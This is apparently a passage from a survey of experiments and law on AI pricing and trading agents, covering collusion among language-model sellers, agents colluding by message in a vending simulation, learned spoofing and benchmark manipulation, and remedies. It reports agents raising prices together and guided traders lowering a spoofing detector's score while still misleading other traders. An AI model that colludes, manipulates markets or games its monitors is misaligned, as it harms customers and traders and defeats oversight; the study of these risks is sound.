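*Who Leads and Who Collects*, from October 2026, studies a market with four sellers. The sellers were agents running on the cheapest models from four companies, with reasoning set as low as possible. Each agent was instructed to act as a firm's pricing manager and "maximize the firm's cumulative profit over the long run". Each combination of models had 20 runs of 200 periods. The competitive price was $1.33 and the monopoly price was $2.05.

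| Models in the market | Average price | Profit index | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | $1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Gemini only | $2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | $1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| GPT only | $2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | $2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | $1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | $1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| All four | $1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

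In most of the GPT sellers' markets, prices rose so far above the monopoly price that customers stopped buying, so the sellers' low profits are not evidence that they competed.

The opening prices explain many of the other results. Gemini sellers started at exactly $3.00 and Claude sellers at exactly $2.50 in all 220 cases for each model. Prices usually fell for about 30 periods, and then Gemini and Claude almost stopped changing them. Prices therefore tended to settle higher in markets with Gemini, unless the other sellers pulled them down first. In four of the Gemini-only runs, prices stayed at $3.00 and each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition, while the agents described a stable cooperative equilibrium in their notes.

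Punishment had little to do with keeping these prices high. After period 30, Gemini lowered its own price in response to only 22% of new undercuts, and Claude to only 18%. With all four sellers at the monopoly price, one could raise its profit by about 70% by dropping to $1.50 while the other three stayed put, but the sellers mostly passed up this gain. DeepSeek was a partial exception. Alongside Gemini, it charged six cents less on average and earned noticeably more.

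Mixing models did not reliably lower profits. The index averaged 0.31 across all the mixed markets and 0.40 across the others, a difference that chance could easily produce. The market with all four models is the best evidence that variety can help customers, but after a correction for the number of comparisons, that result is statistically significant on only one of two tests.

### What the agent sees and how it answers

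*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) uses a harsher market, where the cheapest seller gets every customer and the competitive price is barely above cost. Agents that read the raw history of both sellers' prices and posted one price each period could still keep prices high.

In another arrangement, the agent read a summary of its past results and gave a probability for each possible price. A program then drew prices from those probabilities for the next 25 periods. The prompts were neutral and didn't ask for high prices. When two such agents competed, prices fell towards the competitive level.

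Bichler and colleagues argue that the raw history makes it easy for agents to recognise a shared high price and stick to it. In a summary of profits, a high price that a competitor undercut appears only as a price that earned little, so the agent gives it less weight next time. The two arrangements differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most.

Markets that mixed the two kinds of agent sometimes followed a different pattern, in which one agent posted a very high price and the other learned to charge a little less. The first then occasionally dropped its price to win customers before raising it again. Prices kept changing, but both sellers' prices stayed above cost.

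In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) used another language model to improve the sellers' instructions. Two GPT-5.2 sellers began with the goal "to price in a way that maximizes the user's profits" and advice to try a wide range of prices. After each round of four simulated markets, the optimizing model read both sellers' records and rewrote their shared guidance. By the third round, the guidance was to keep a steady distance from the competitor's price, avoid ties and stop experimenting sooner.

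Prices became steadier, and each seller's profit moved closer to its monopoly level (p = 0.03). The sellers behaved similarly in four new markets. But their total profit didn't change significantly, so the guidance seems to have made an existing pattern more stable without making it more profitable. The second model also had the task of raising the sellers' combined profit, so this resembles coordination through a shared adviser more than sellers independently learning to collude.

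Across these experiments, high prices lasted when sellers could see a competitor holding its price and did the same. Prices fell when a seller couldn't see this, had no reason to consider the future, or kept cutting its own price anyway. The GPT sellers are a partial exception because their prices stayed high but never settled.

### Auctions, trading and running a business

Fish and colleagues also tested GPT-4 as a bidder. Two agents repeatedly bid for an item worth the same to both, and the higher bidder won and paid its bid. Competition should push the bids up to the item's full value. The researchers again told the agents to maximise long-run profit, and reminded them either that lower bids bring more profit when they win or that higher bids win more often. Both statements are true, and neither reminder referred to the other bidder. With the first reminder, each agent's profit averaged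 11.5% of the item's value, so the winner paid about 77% of that value. With the second, each agent's profit averaged 0.6%.

An order book is a kind of double auction, a market in which both buyers and sellers post prices. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) studies collusion between language models in this kind of market.

Holding out for a high price can be harder there than in a shop. Suppose two sellers each have one unit that cost them $80, and two buyers would pay up to $100. If both sellers insist on $98, each can make $18. But if a buyer is already bidding $90, either seller can lock in a $10 profit immediately. A seller who expects the other to accept that bid has a reason to accept it first.

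The agents in the pricing experiments could signal to each other only through prices, but agents in a real business might also have email. Fish and colleagues point to a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. In the experiment, which used a long simulation of a vending-machine business called Vending-Bench, the models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude. A message proposing a price is much closer to what antitrust law forbids than two shops matching each other's prices without discussing them.

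How worrying such conduct is depends partly on the instruction. If a firm tells a model to make as much money as possible by any means, the firm has arguably asked for price fixing. Price fixing is more worrying when the model was only asked to run a shop, because the idea then came from the model. The pricing instructions quoted above fall between these two cases. They make profit the goal, and in Fish's case the top priority, but they don't call for profit by any means, and they don't mention the law.

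### Did the models discover this or read about it?

A language model might keep prices high because it learned from market feedback that doing so is profitable, or because it learned from text that sensible businesses avoid price wars. The first would be much closer to what Q-learning sellers do. Keppo and colleagues deliberately leave open which explanation is right, on the grounds that customers pay the same price either way. But the explanation matters for predicting what a model will do in an unfamiliar market.

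Some of the behaviour can't have come from feedback, because Gemini and Claude chose their opening prices before they had seen any sales. Most of these experiments also use the market that Calvano and colleagues made famous in 2020, often with the same numbers, so a model may have read what the competitive and monopoly prices are. Fish and colleagues multiplied all prices by 3.2 or 10 in two-thirds of their runs, which makes copying the numbers harder, but a model could still recall the general lesson. Fish and colleagues also suggest that papers like their own might teach future models to collude.

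When Keppo and colleagues told two GPT-5-mini agents to care only about current profit, prices fell to about $1.05, just above cost. That is the textbook result of competition between sellers of identical products, but in this market customers don't all switch to the cheapest seller. At $1.05 each agent would earn about $23 per 1,000 customers, and either could more than triple that by raising its price to $1.33. An agent guided by its profits should have noticed this, so these two seem to have relied on a familiar account of price competition that doesn't apply to this market.

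There is also evidence that the models can learn from feedback. Keppo and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 run a shop with no competitor, without telling it how customers would respond. It tried prices as high as $5.00 and settled at $1.82, within 1% of the best price. Bichler and colleagues could explain the behaviour of their probability-setting agents with a simple search rule that keeps most of the previous plan, gives more weight to prices that recently earned well, and only occasionally tries higher ones. The rule contains no economics, so the agents could have behaved this way without using any.

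In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, forms of the word "collusion" appear in the notes for 21% to 34% of decisions by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, but for only 0.1% of GPT's. The first three models evidently associate the situation with something in their training data, but they might have set the same prices without using the word.

A better test would use a market in which the usual advice against price cuts is wrong. Suppose an island has one ferry and one hotel, and every visitor needs both. If the number of visitors is 100 minus the two prices combined, and we ignore costs, the businesses will each charge about $33 and earn $1,111 if they set prices independently. If they cooperate, each will charge $25 and earn $1,250. Agents that learned to cooperate from their profits would therefore lower their prices, while agents repeating the usual advice would not.

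Economics textbooks cover this case too, so researchers should also have some agents play the same game without business vocabulary, choosing numbers to earn points. If agents cooperate when the game is about ferries and hotels but not when it is about points, they are probably relying on what they have read.

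## What enforcement records can and cannot prove

Researchers who run a simulation know exactly what they told an agent to do, and they can run it again with different instructions. Regulators can't rerun a past trading day. But their cases come from real markets, where the other traders had money at stake and good reason to detect the manipulation. Coscia's profits in such a market are better evidence that spoofing works than any profit in a simulator.

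Enforcement cases are much worse evidence of how often manipulation happens or which kind is most common. A case becomes public only if a regulator notices the trading, decides to pursue it and can prove whatever the law requires.

### What proved intent

In the American manipulation cases described earlier, the authorities relied heavily on evidence of what people wanted. In emails, Athena's staff had discussed the effect of their trading. In Coscia's case, the evidence included his programs' cancellation rules, his programmer's testimony, and the difference in how often his small and large orders traded.

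Suppose instead that an agent had learned the same strategy from its profits. There would be no emails about the strategy, because nobody planned it. The specification would name a reward, such as trading profit, and the programmer could truthfully testify that she had asked for nothing else. Only the order statistics would still look like spoofing, as they did for Byrd's learned spoofer. But they are weak proof of intent by themselves, because honest traders also cancel many orders.

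Regulators have also penalised firms, including Knight and Citigroup, for weak controls that led to unintended price movements, but not for manipulation. Those accidents were easy to notice because they were sudden and enormous. Manipulation learned by a trading algorithm would make money, so the firm would have less reason to look into it, and an investigator might find neither a plan nor a malfunction.

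### What the lack of a learned case means

None of the enforcement cases described so far involves an allegation that an algorithm found the manipulative strategy by itself. Ropes & Gray's *Enforcement Attorneys Analyze AI's Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026) discusses how regulators might prove intent if an algorithm did so, and its examples come from academic studies. The enforcement cases described here are only the best known, so one of the many smaller cases may still involve an algorithm that learned to manipulate.

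Even a complete list of public cases that included no learned manipulation would be weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Suppose that half of all manipulation were learned, and that regulators brought a public case against one in 10 planned schemes but only one in 500 learned ones. About 2% of public cases would then involve a learned strategy, and a set of 30 cases would include none about 55% of the time. If no manipulation were learned, a set of 30 would include none every time. Finding none should therefore raise the odds that no manipulation is learned, rather than half of it, by a factor of less than two. The rates are invented, but the conclusion holds whenever learned manipulation is much harder to prove.

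A short list of enforcement cases can be weak evidence that manipulation is rare. Under the older rules of American futures law, the CFTC won only one manipulation case in 37 years, although it settled others. Such cases were hard to win because the agency had to prove both intent and an artificial price, and courts found "artificial price" very hard to define.

An algorithm should be easier to investigate than a person in one respect. If the firm kept a copy of its agent, investigators could retrain it in a simulated market without the contract whose payout depends on a benchmark. Retraining matters because the original agent might keep trading as it had learned to, even with the contract removed. If the retrained agent no longer bought heavily before the close, the contract probably caused the original purchases. This test would show why the agent traded as it did, but not that anyone at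 the firm wanted it to.

### Intent in American law

Lawyers at Ropes & Gray write that under Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the main American law against fraud in share trading, regulators have to prove an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud, which lawyers call scienter. Regulators also have to prove a manipulative or deceptive act, and courts disagree about whether genuine trades, made openly, can count as one. In 2001 one federal appeals court accepted in *Markowski v. SEC* that a trader's purpose can be enough, but another, in *GFL Advantage Fund v. Colkitt*, required something more that misled the market.

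For futures, the Dodd-Frank Act added three bans, each with a different mental element. Guidance from the CFTC (2013) explains them.

- Buying above the lowest available offer, or selling below the highest available bid, is an offence whatever the trader intended.
- Disrupting trading in the closing period requires at least recklessness, which means conduct so careless that the trader must almost certainly have known what he was doing.
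- Spoofing requires an intent to cancel the order before it trades, and recklessness is not enough.

The closing period includes any window in which trades set a settlement price, and a trader can also break the rule by building up a large position before it. But a large effect on the settlement price is not a violation by itself.

The CFTC says that a single order can break the law against spoofing, and that a partly filled order can still be a spoof. The agency looks at the trader's pattern of orders and how often they trade. A federal court quoted this guidance when it set out the law in *U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Oystacher et al* (Justia).

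If a firm releases an agent like Byrd's and the agent learns to spoof, the firm may have been reckless in ignoring an obvious risk. The spoofing ban probably doesn't cover recklessness unless somebody intended the cancellations. The firm could face more legal risk if the agent does this near the close, because recklessness is enough for the offence of disrupting the closing period, and the CFTC says unfilled orders can do that by sending false signals.

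### Effects in European law

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation puts more weight on what orders do to the market. Its basic definition of manipulation doesn't mention intent. It covers trades, orders and other behaviour that give, or are likely to give, misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or that hold a price at an artificial level. Such conduct doesn't count as manipulation if the trader shows that they had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. The regulation also covers behaviour that manipulates the calculation of a benchmark. Intent still matters for criminal penalties, because a separate directive requires EU countries to criminalise manipulation, but only for serious and intentional cases.

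Another EU law, MiFID II, requires firms to test and monitor their trading algorithms and to make sure that nobody can use them to break the market abuse rules. Its detailed standards require firms to test an algorithm before releasing or substantially updating it. A regulator can therefore penalise a firm for poor testing without proving manipulation.

### An agent that learns to push a settlement price

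Suppose a firm rewards a trading agent based on the value of its whole portfolio, which includes contracts that settle on the average price of a future in the last two minutes of the day. Nobody mentions the settlement price to the agent, but it learns to overpay for futures in those two minutes, much as the agent in Shearer and Rauterberg's simulation did. It loses $120 a day on the futures and gains $500 on the contracts.

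The software isn't a legal person, so only the firm and its staff can be liable. The table shows how the American and European rules apply to the same conduct.

| Rule | If nobody at the firm has noticed | If staff notice and leave the agent running |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on price manipulation | Hard to prove, because nobody intended an artificial price | Firm and staff could be liable |
| US closing-period rule | Firm could be liable if releasing the agent was reckless | Firm and staff probably liable |
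| US spoofing ban | Doesn't apply, because the agent wants its orders to trade | Doesn't apply |
| EU ban on manipulation | Firm could be liable for the effect on the price | Firm could be liable, and so could staff who took part in the decision |
| EU criminal law | Unlikely to apply without intent | Staff could be liable in a serious case |
| EU testing and monitoring duties | Firm liable if its tests or monitoring were inadequate | Firm probably liable |

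Under the American rules, a lot depends on when somebody notices the danger. A developer who never considered it was careless, but the CFTC says negligence doesn't violate the closing-period rule. That excuse gets weaker as researchers publish more experiments in which agents learn to push benchmarks, and it becomes very weak once a daily report shows losses in the last two minutes alongside larger gains on the contracts. Unfortunately, this means a firm can make intent harder to prove by not looking closely at how its agent makes money.

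The European testing duty discourages this, but the agent would look harmless if the firm tested it only on recorded prices. If the agent keeps learning after release, its strategy can also change without anyone deciding to update it. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) similarly object in *The Agentic Regulator* that the model-validation rules American banks follow assume stable models and one-time checks. They propose continuous checks beside each model, at the firm and at the regulator, plus independent audits.

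The threat of a fine may also be too weak. *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU MAR Enforcement Regime* argues that liability under the Market Abuse Regulation can fail to deter manipulation by AI, which leaves other traders to bear the cost. In the example, the firm makes $380 a day, or $95,000 over 250 trading days. If it had a one-in-500 chance of being caught, the fine would have to be $47.5 million to offset the expected gain.

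### Competition law needs an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price fixing, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A shop can lawfully match its competitor's prices, even if both end up charging far more than they would under competition. If two real shops used software like the Q-learning sellers in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, the owners would not have made an agreement.

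It also wouldn't matter much if a shop owner noticed that the software was keeping prices high and left it running, because the owner would still have no agreement with anyone. The trading firm in the last example would be in serious trouble if it noticed what its software was doing and left it running.

### RealPage

The best-known American case on pricing software concerns RealPage, whose programs recommend apartment rents to landlords. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), landlords gave RealPage confidential data on their leases and occupancy, which it used to recommend prices to their competitors. Some of its products also included "guardrails", rules that overrode the model in ways that tended to raise rents.

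The government's theory was that by licensing RealPage's software and using it as designed, landlords agreed with the company to share data and align their prices. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), on a proposed settlement with the apartment manager Willow Bridge, adds that the landlords understood the likely effect on prices. This theory doesn't require landlords to have spoken to each other, but it does require a common supplier, so it wouldn't apply to two shops that each trained their own software.

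The settlement with RealPage has several main terms.

- When the software recommends a rent, it generally can't use confidential data from competing properties.
- RealPage can train its models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from active leases.
- Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and must set their own limits on price changes, which have to be the same for increases and decreases.
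- A monitor will check compliance for three years.

Under its settlement, RealPage pays no damages and admits no wrongdoing, Fortune (2025) reported. A judge approved the settlement in May 2026, according to WSOC-TV, while North Carolina's own case continued. That July, the government proposed a settlement with Willow Bridge that would let officials inspect the code of the company's own pricing software. They would need that kind of evidence to find out whether a program had learned to keep rents high.

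Renters have also sued, and Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a court approved their class settlements in October 2026. The defendants in those settlements deny wrongdoing, and according to the official website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the court hasn't decided who is right.

The government alleged that people designed RealPage's software to align prices, so the case is not a public example of algorithms learning to collude. The settlements left even that allegation untested at trial. The settlement payments to renters are weak evidence too, because a landlord may settle to avoid the cost of a trial.

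### California's AB 325

California's AB 325, which amended the state's antitrust law, took effect on 1 January 2026. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Algorithmic Accountability* explains that the law covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method used by two or more people that relies on competitor data for purposes such as recommending or aligning prices. The law prohibits using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. Morgan Lewis' *California’s Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026) adds that it is unlawful to coerce others into adopting the prices that such an algorithm recommends.

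Two shops that separately gave the same language model their competitor's prices might well be using a common pricing algorithm, but they would have broken the law only if they had conspired or coerced someone. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* therefore suggests that the law may prohibit little that was previously legal.

AB 325 could have a bigger effect on which cases survive long enough to produce evidence. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, a complaint now has to make a conspiracy plausible but doesn't have to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. Plaintiffs usually can't see a competitor's code or messages until a judge lets the case proceed. The easier standard should let more cases reach that stage, including some in which the software turns out to have acted without any agreement. Morgan Lewis says it is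 unclear whether federal courts will apply this standard.

Lawyers are trying to extend these cases beyond rent. A proposed class action from June 2026 accuses Marathon, BP and other fuel retailers of giving confidential data and pricing decisions to Kalibrate, according to Law360's *Marathon, BP Accused Of Using Algorithm To Fix Gas Prices*. The suit relies on California antitrust law and, like the rent cases, alleges a common supplier.

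### Should manipulation law drop intent?

Barr and colleagues used a learned benchmark manipulator to argue that manipulation law could fail. They propose defining manipulation by what a trader does instead of what the trader intended. This would remove the main obstacle to a case against the firm in the earlier example, because a regulator could establish from trading records alone that the firm's agent repeatedly lost money on trades that raised the value of its contracts.

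Azzutti (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, reaches a related conclusion about European law. He distinguishes autonomous misconduct by AI, deliberate misuse by people, unintended consequences, and cases in which the AI is the victim. He proposes a definition of manipulation centred on harm, with several layers of criminal and administrative liability. He finds serious gaps in the European rules, even though their basic definition already doesn't require intent. Changing the definition is apparently not enough if regulators can't detect the conduct or decide who should answer for it.

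The main objection to a law that doesn't require proof of intent is that it would catch ordinary large trades. When the CFTC was writing its guidance, industry groups told it that many legitimate practices look exactly like the banned ones. For example, a trader might order more than she needs to make sure she gets enough, then cancel the rest. A 2019 post on Oxford Law Blogs warns against stretching the definition of manipulation to cover mere market activity, and says regulators need to look at a whole strategy to identify manipulative intent.

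I think this is a serious objection to a rule that looks only at prices. Suppose an index fund has to buy 100,000 shares at the close because its investors put in money that day, and its purchases raise the price by five cents. A manipulator could place the same orders and raise the price by the same amount.

A rule that also took the trader's other holdings into account would work better. Suppose an honest trader owns 1,000 shares and has a contract covering the same number, which gains $1 per share for every dollar the closing price falls. She sells her shares at the close, which lowers the price by five cents. She loses $50 on the shares and gains $50 on the contract, so she has no reason to push the price down. If her contract covered 7,000 shares, she would gain $350 on it and be $300 ahead. A regulator could treat the second position as suspicious without knowing her intentions.

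Such a rule would still catch some honest traders. The trader with the larger contract might have entered it and sold her shares simply because she expected the price to fall. A regulator could let her explain herself, as European law does, but then the rule would again depend on her reasons. If the trader were a learning agent, the firm might have to retrain it without the contract and show that it still sold.

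## Changing the reward, the actions or the market

Firms and exchanges can try to prevent manipulation instead of leaving a regulator to prove it afterwards. A firm chooses what to reward its agent for and which orders the agent can send. Exchanges and benchmark operators set the rules that determine how much it costs to move a price and how much anyone gains from doing so.

### Leaving outside holdings out of the reward

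The agent in the legal example lost $120 a day on futures to gain $500 on contracts that settled at the price it pushed up. If the firm leaves the contracts out of the reward, the same trades produce a reward of −$120, and the agent learns to avoid them. This easy change would remove the incentive for the benchmark manipulation that Shearer and Rauterberg's agent learned.

This change causes problems when the futures are meant to offset the contracts, because an agent that sees only the futures would treat a sensible hedge as a pointless risk. The firm could instead include the contracts but value them at a benchmark recalculated without the agent's own trades. In the earlier example, other traders had exchanged 1,000 shares at $10 and the agent bought 100 at $10.22. Without the agent's purchase, the average stays at $10, so the $22 it overpaid brings no reward. The recalculated average would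 still rise if the agent's buying led other traders to pay more.

A firm can also reintroduce outside holdings without noticing. If an agent ends the day with 5,000 shares and the firm values them at the closing price, the agent gains $50 for every cent it adds to the close. The firm could instead value them at the next day's average price, which is harder to influence. None of this helps against spoofing or round trips, because they don't need an outside holding.

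### Rewarding an agent less when it seems to spoof

After his unrestricted agent had learned to mislead other traders with large bids, Byrd trained two more agents with the same six actions. This time he guided them with his spoofing detector's score, Θ (theta), which runs from 0 to 1. For one agent, he reduced the reward *r* from each profitable sale:

$$r' = r \times (1 - \Theta)$$

A profit of $1,000 counts as $245 if the score is 0.755, and as $928 if it is 0.072.

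For the other agent, he left the reward alone and re-ranked the actions. Byrd's agents choose at random, but favour actions with a higher estimated value *Q*. Before each choice, the program added each possible action to the agent's recent history, scored the result and multiplied that action's value by 1 − Θ. The probability of choosing action *a* became

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{Q_a(1-\Theta_a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q_b(1-\Theta_b)}}$$

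Suppose placing another bid has a value of 3 and a score of 0.9, while doing nothing has a value of 1 and a score of 0. The adjustment reduces how often the agent bids from 88% of the time to 33%. It has the opposite effect when values are negative, because multiplying them by 1 − Θ raises them toward zero. If both actions had a value of −2, the agent would choose the suspicious one 86% of the time.

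The table gives average daily results in dollars. The last column is for whichever of the ten book-reading traders was closest to the exchange and so reacted fastest.

| Trader | Detector score | Profit | Average book-reading trader | Fastest book-reading trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest rule | 0.000 | 517 | −1,654 | 1,985 |
| Learner with re-ranked actions | 0.043 | 21,871 | −83,964 | −12,070 |
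| Learner with changed reward | 0.072 | 19,987 | −86,130 | −10,882 |
| Spoofing rule | 0.842 | 48,627 | −158,853 | −14,827 |
| Learner without guidance | 0.755 | 61,764 | −756,587 | −214,718 |

### Did the guided agents stop manipulating?

Byrd concludes that the guided agents made good profits without learning to spoof. The detector scores support this, but the earnings and losses don't. The guided agents earned about forty times as much as the honest rule. The book-reading traders lost about fifty times as much to the guided agents as to the honest rule, and more than half as much as they lost to a rule written to spoof. The fastest of these traders did nearly as badly against the guided agents as against the spoofing rule.

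Byrd acknowledges that he equates spoofing with a high detector score, and that the guidance can inhibit only what the detector recognises. His detector ignores order size, which is a large part of what makes a false bid misleading.

The changed reward gave the agent a strong incentive to lower its score, but little reason to give up the profits from misleading others. If the unguided learner had gone on spoofing as before, its reduced reward would have been roughly $15,000 a day (0.245 × $61,764), still about 30 times the honest rule's profit. Honest trading would have earned more only if the score had exceeded 0.99.

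A more innocent explanation is that the guided agents could leave large bids waiting in the book, which the honest rule never did, and those bids would mislead the book-readers even if the agents wanted the bids filled. To find out how much of the profit came from misleading others, Byrd could hide the agents' waiting bids from the ten book-readers and run the market again. If the profit fell from $20,000 to something like $500, nearly all of it had depended on the book-readers' reactions.

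Training the detector and the trader against each other doesn't settle the question either. Kurshan and colleagues, who include Byrd, report that a detector trained this way eventually forced a spoofing model to become an honest market maker. Byrd's 2022 paper describes very similar work as a spoofer learning to disguise itself as a market maker. An honest market maker and a disguised spoofer might leave the same order records, so researchers also need to measure the effects on other traders.

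### Removing cancellation and capping orders

Byrd's restricted learner, which could only buy, sell or do nothing, showed no sign of spoofing. It earned about a fifth less than the honest rule, so the restriction cost little in that market.

A market maker would lose much more if she couldn't cancel orders. Suppose she bids for 100 shares at $9.99, offers 100 at $10.01, and earns about $1 whenever one of these orders trades. If bad news lowers the shares' value to $9.90 and she can't withdraw her bid, somebody will sell to her and she will lose $9. She would have to quote a wider spread to cover such losses, and honest traders would pay it. Round trips and benchmark manipulation would remain possible, because they don't depend on cancelling orders.

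A milder restriction is to limit the size of orders. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested such limits on two language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, in a simulated order book. Software checked each order before it reached the market and rejected orders larger than twice the usual quantity at the best price, orders at too many different prices, and orders that would trade with the agent's own. It also capped the total quantity the agent could have waiting on one side of the book.

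With these checks, Sonnet completed about 15% fewer trades as a market maker. The size limits weren't the main reason, since 63 of its 89 rejected orders broke the rule on the number of prices and only nine broke the cap on the total.

Nandi and colleagues also searched by computer for profitable false-order strategies. The best strategy they found with the cap gained roughly 40% less from other traders' reactions than the best without it. That figure is approximate, because the searches varied a good deal from run to run, and it assumes that larger orders move prices further. When they tested this assumption in ABIDES, an order equal to the usual quantity at the best price moved the price about as far within a second as one six times as large. If real markets behave like that, a cap at twice the usual quantity would achieve very little.

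The checks also make an agent look better behaved than it is. Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions without them and in none with them, but only because the software rejected 16 orders that would have led to such trades. Similarly, one of the alarms for false orders went off at three times the usual quantity, but the cap stopped the agent at twice the usual quantity, so the alarm could not have gone off whatever the agent was trying to do.

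### Training on prices that don't react

Mizuta's search found manipulation only when the agent's orders moved prices, so a firm might train its agent on recorded prices to keep it from learning to manipulate. But an agent that hasn't learned to account for its own price impact also trades badly.

Suppose an asset is worth $1.20 more than its current price, and each share the agent buys raises the price by a tenth of a cent. An agent that knows this buys 600 shares, pays 60 cents a share above the starting price, and makes $360. An agent trained on recorded prices has learned that every share earns $1.20, so it buys as many as it can. If its limit is 1,500 shares, it drives the price up by $1.50, which is 30 cents above the asset's value, and loses $450. Training on recorded prices prevents an agent from learning to manipulate the market, but it can increase how much the agent moves prices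 as a side effect of trading.

A compromise is to train the agent in a simulator where large orders get worse prices but the market price recovers before the next order. The agent then learns to keep its orders small, and every round trip loses money on average. This protection may not last if the agent keeps learning after release, because real prices don't always recover.

### Benchmarks that cost more to move

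With a volume-weighted average, a manipulator that overpays breaks even when its outside holding equals the total number of shares traded in the averaging period. A longer period raises the holding it needs because more shares are traded. A manipulator that buys 100 shares needs a holding of 1,100 units if other traders exchange 1,000 shares in the period, and 10,100 units if they exchange 10,000.

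Darrell Duffie and Piotr Dworczak discuss this remedy and its limits in the World Economic Forum's *How to make financial benchmarks more robust* (2014). In their model, it is usually impossible to remove manipulation completely, partly because the contracts tied to a benchmark can be much larger than the market used to calculate it. Even where it is possible, the benchmark would have to make such poor use of honest trades that it would be less accurate than one that tolerates some manipulation.

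The best benchmark in Duffie and Dworczak's *Robust Benchmark Design* (2014) gives almost no weight to small trades, because it costs little to make a small trade at a distorted price. They cite a reported case in which oil traders sold a little at a loss to lower a published price and then bought shiploads. The weight should rise with the size of the trade and then level off, so that one manipulator with a very large trade can't dominate the average. But a trader could get around this limit by splitting one large trade into several. The paper shows that if the benchmark's operator can't detect splitting, the best linear unbiased benchmark is the volume-weighted average, because splitting a trade doesn't change its total weight.

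Shearer and Rauterberg's agent manipulated this kind of benchmark by overpaying. A median would have been much harder to move this way. If 1,000 shares have traded at $10 and the agent buys 100 at any higher price, the median share still traded at $10.

*From Means to Medians* shows that the better choice depends on the cost of distorting each price. Suppose a benchmark combines nine prices, all $10, and a manipulator wants to raise it by 10 cents.

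| Cost of distorting a price | Cheapest way to move the mean | Cheapest way to move the median |
|---|---|---|
| $1 times the square of the distortion in cents | Raise all nine by 10 cents: $900 | Raise five by 10 cents: $500 |
| $50 each, however large the distortion | Raise one by 90 cents: $50 | Raise five by 10 cents: $250 |

The mean is harder to move when the manipulator's cost depends on the size of the distortion, and the median is harder to move when it depends on the number of prices distorted. When both costs matter, the best benchmark is often a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest prices and averages the rest. The paper uses this to explain why traditional markets mostly use means and cryptocurrency platforms mostly use medians. On cryptocurrency platforms, very short loans can make a large distortion nearly as cheap as a small one, but the manipulator still has to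 pay for at least one transaction per price.

A longer averaging period has a drawback for honest users too. The Full FX's *FX Fixes* reports that in currency markets, a longer period lowers clients' costs but increases the risk for dealers who have promised to trade at the benchmark. A longer period also wouldn't have prevented the main pattern that SEBI alleges against Jane Street, in which the firm profited by buying and selling options at distorted prices in the morning.

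### Auctions, hidden orders, charges and pauses

Exchanges have more reason to design against spoofing because it is hard to police. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How to Tackle Spoofing Through Market Design* (2024) points out that supervisors mainly look for abnormal price changes, while fast spoofers often trade tiny quantities repeatedly.

An exchange can replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, collecting orders for a short interval, perhaps a second, and executing them together at a single price. A false bid can still mislead traders who see it before the auction, but the spoofer has to withdraw it in time or risk buying the shares. If the exchange keeps orders secret until the auction, the false bid can't mislead anyone. *The Spoofing Resistance of Frequent Call Markets* (Liu, Polukarov and colleagues, 2022) found that spoofing is less frequent and has less effect on prices with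 these auctions than with continuous trading. However, honest traders have to wait for each auction. Auctions also don't prevent benchmark manipulation, since Athena targeted Nasdaq's closing auction by trading in the ordinary market just before it.

An exchange can also keep continuous trading but hide part of the order book. *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation* found that this reduced manipulation and benefited traders overall. Spoofers could send orders to discover what was hidden, but the effort and risk outweighed the gains. Honest traders use the open book to judge supply and demand, so hiding too much of it would defeat its purpose.

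A charge on cancelled orders reduces the spoofer's profit. The cycle described earlier earned $2 and involved cancelling a bid for 900 shares. A charge of a quarter of a cent per cancelled share would cost the spoofer $2.25 and make the cycle unprofitable. But an honest market maker who cancels five orders of 100 shares for each one that trades would pay $1.25 in charges to earn $1. A small charge per message burdens market makers less, but Byrd's learner paid one and still learned to spoof.

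The exchange could charge only traders who send unusually many orders and cancellations for each trade. But when Nandi and colleagues tested an alarm based on this ratio, it went off in 22 of 100 sessions in which a large market maker was trading honestly.

Trading pauses work against large, fast price movements. They give other traders time to look for news and place new orders, so the price may fall back before someone who pushed it up can sell. They would not have stopped Athena in the earlier example, because it moved a $20 share by only five cents. They are more useful in a crash. The selling program of May 2010 followed the previous minute's volume, so a full minute's pause would have left it with no volume to follow. The actual pause lasted only five seconds, but it gave buyers a chance to return.

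### India's limits on index options

India has changed the options market instead of the benchmark. In October 2024, SEBI restricted each exchange to weekly options on a single index, which ended weekly Bank Nifty options and left fewer expiry days to exploit. It also raised the minimum contract size. In September 2025, two months after its order against Jane Street, it capped a firm's intraday net position in index options at 5,000 crore rupees.

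The position limit reduces the gain from moving the index. On 17 January 2024, a 0.19% drop in the index would have covered Jane Street's loss on shares and stock futures. If its position had been 5,000 crore instead of 32,115 crore, the index would have had to fall by 1.2% to cover the same loss, about half of that day's fall after the early peak. A manipulator could respond by spending less and trying to move the index less, so the limit makes manipulation less profitable but doesn't rule it out.

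### Warnings, penalties and a third seller

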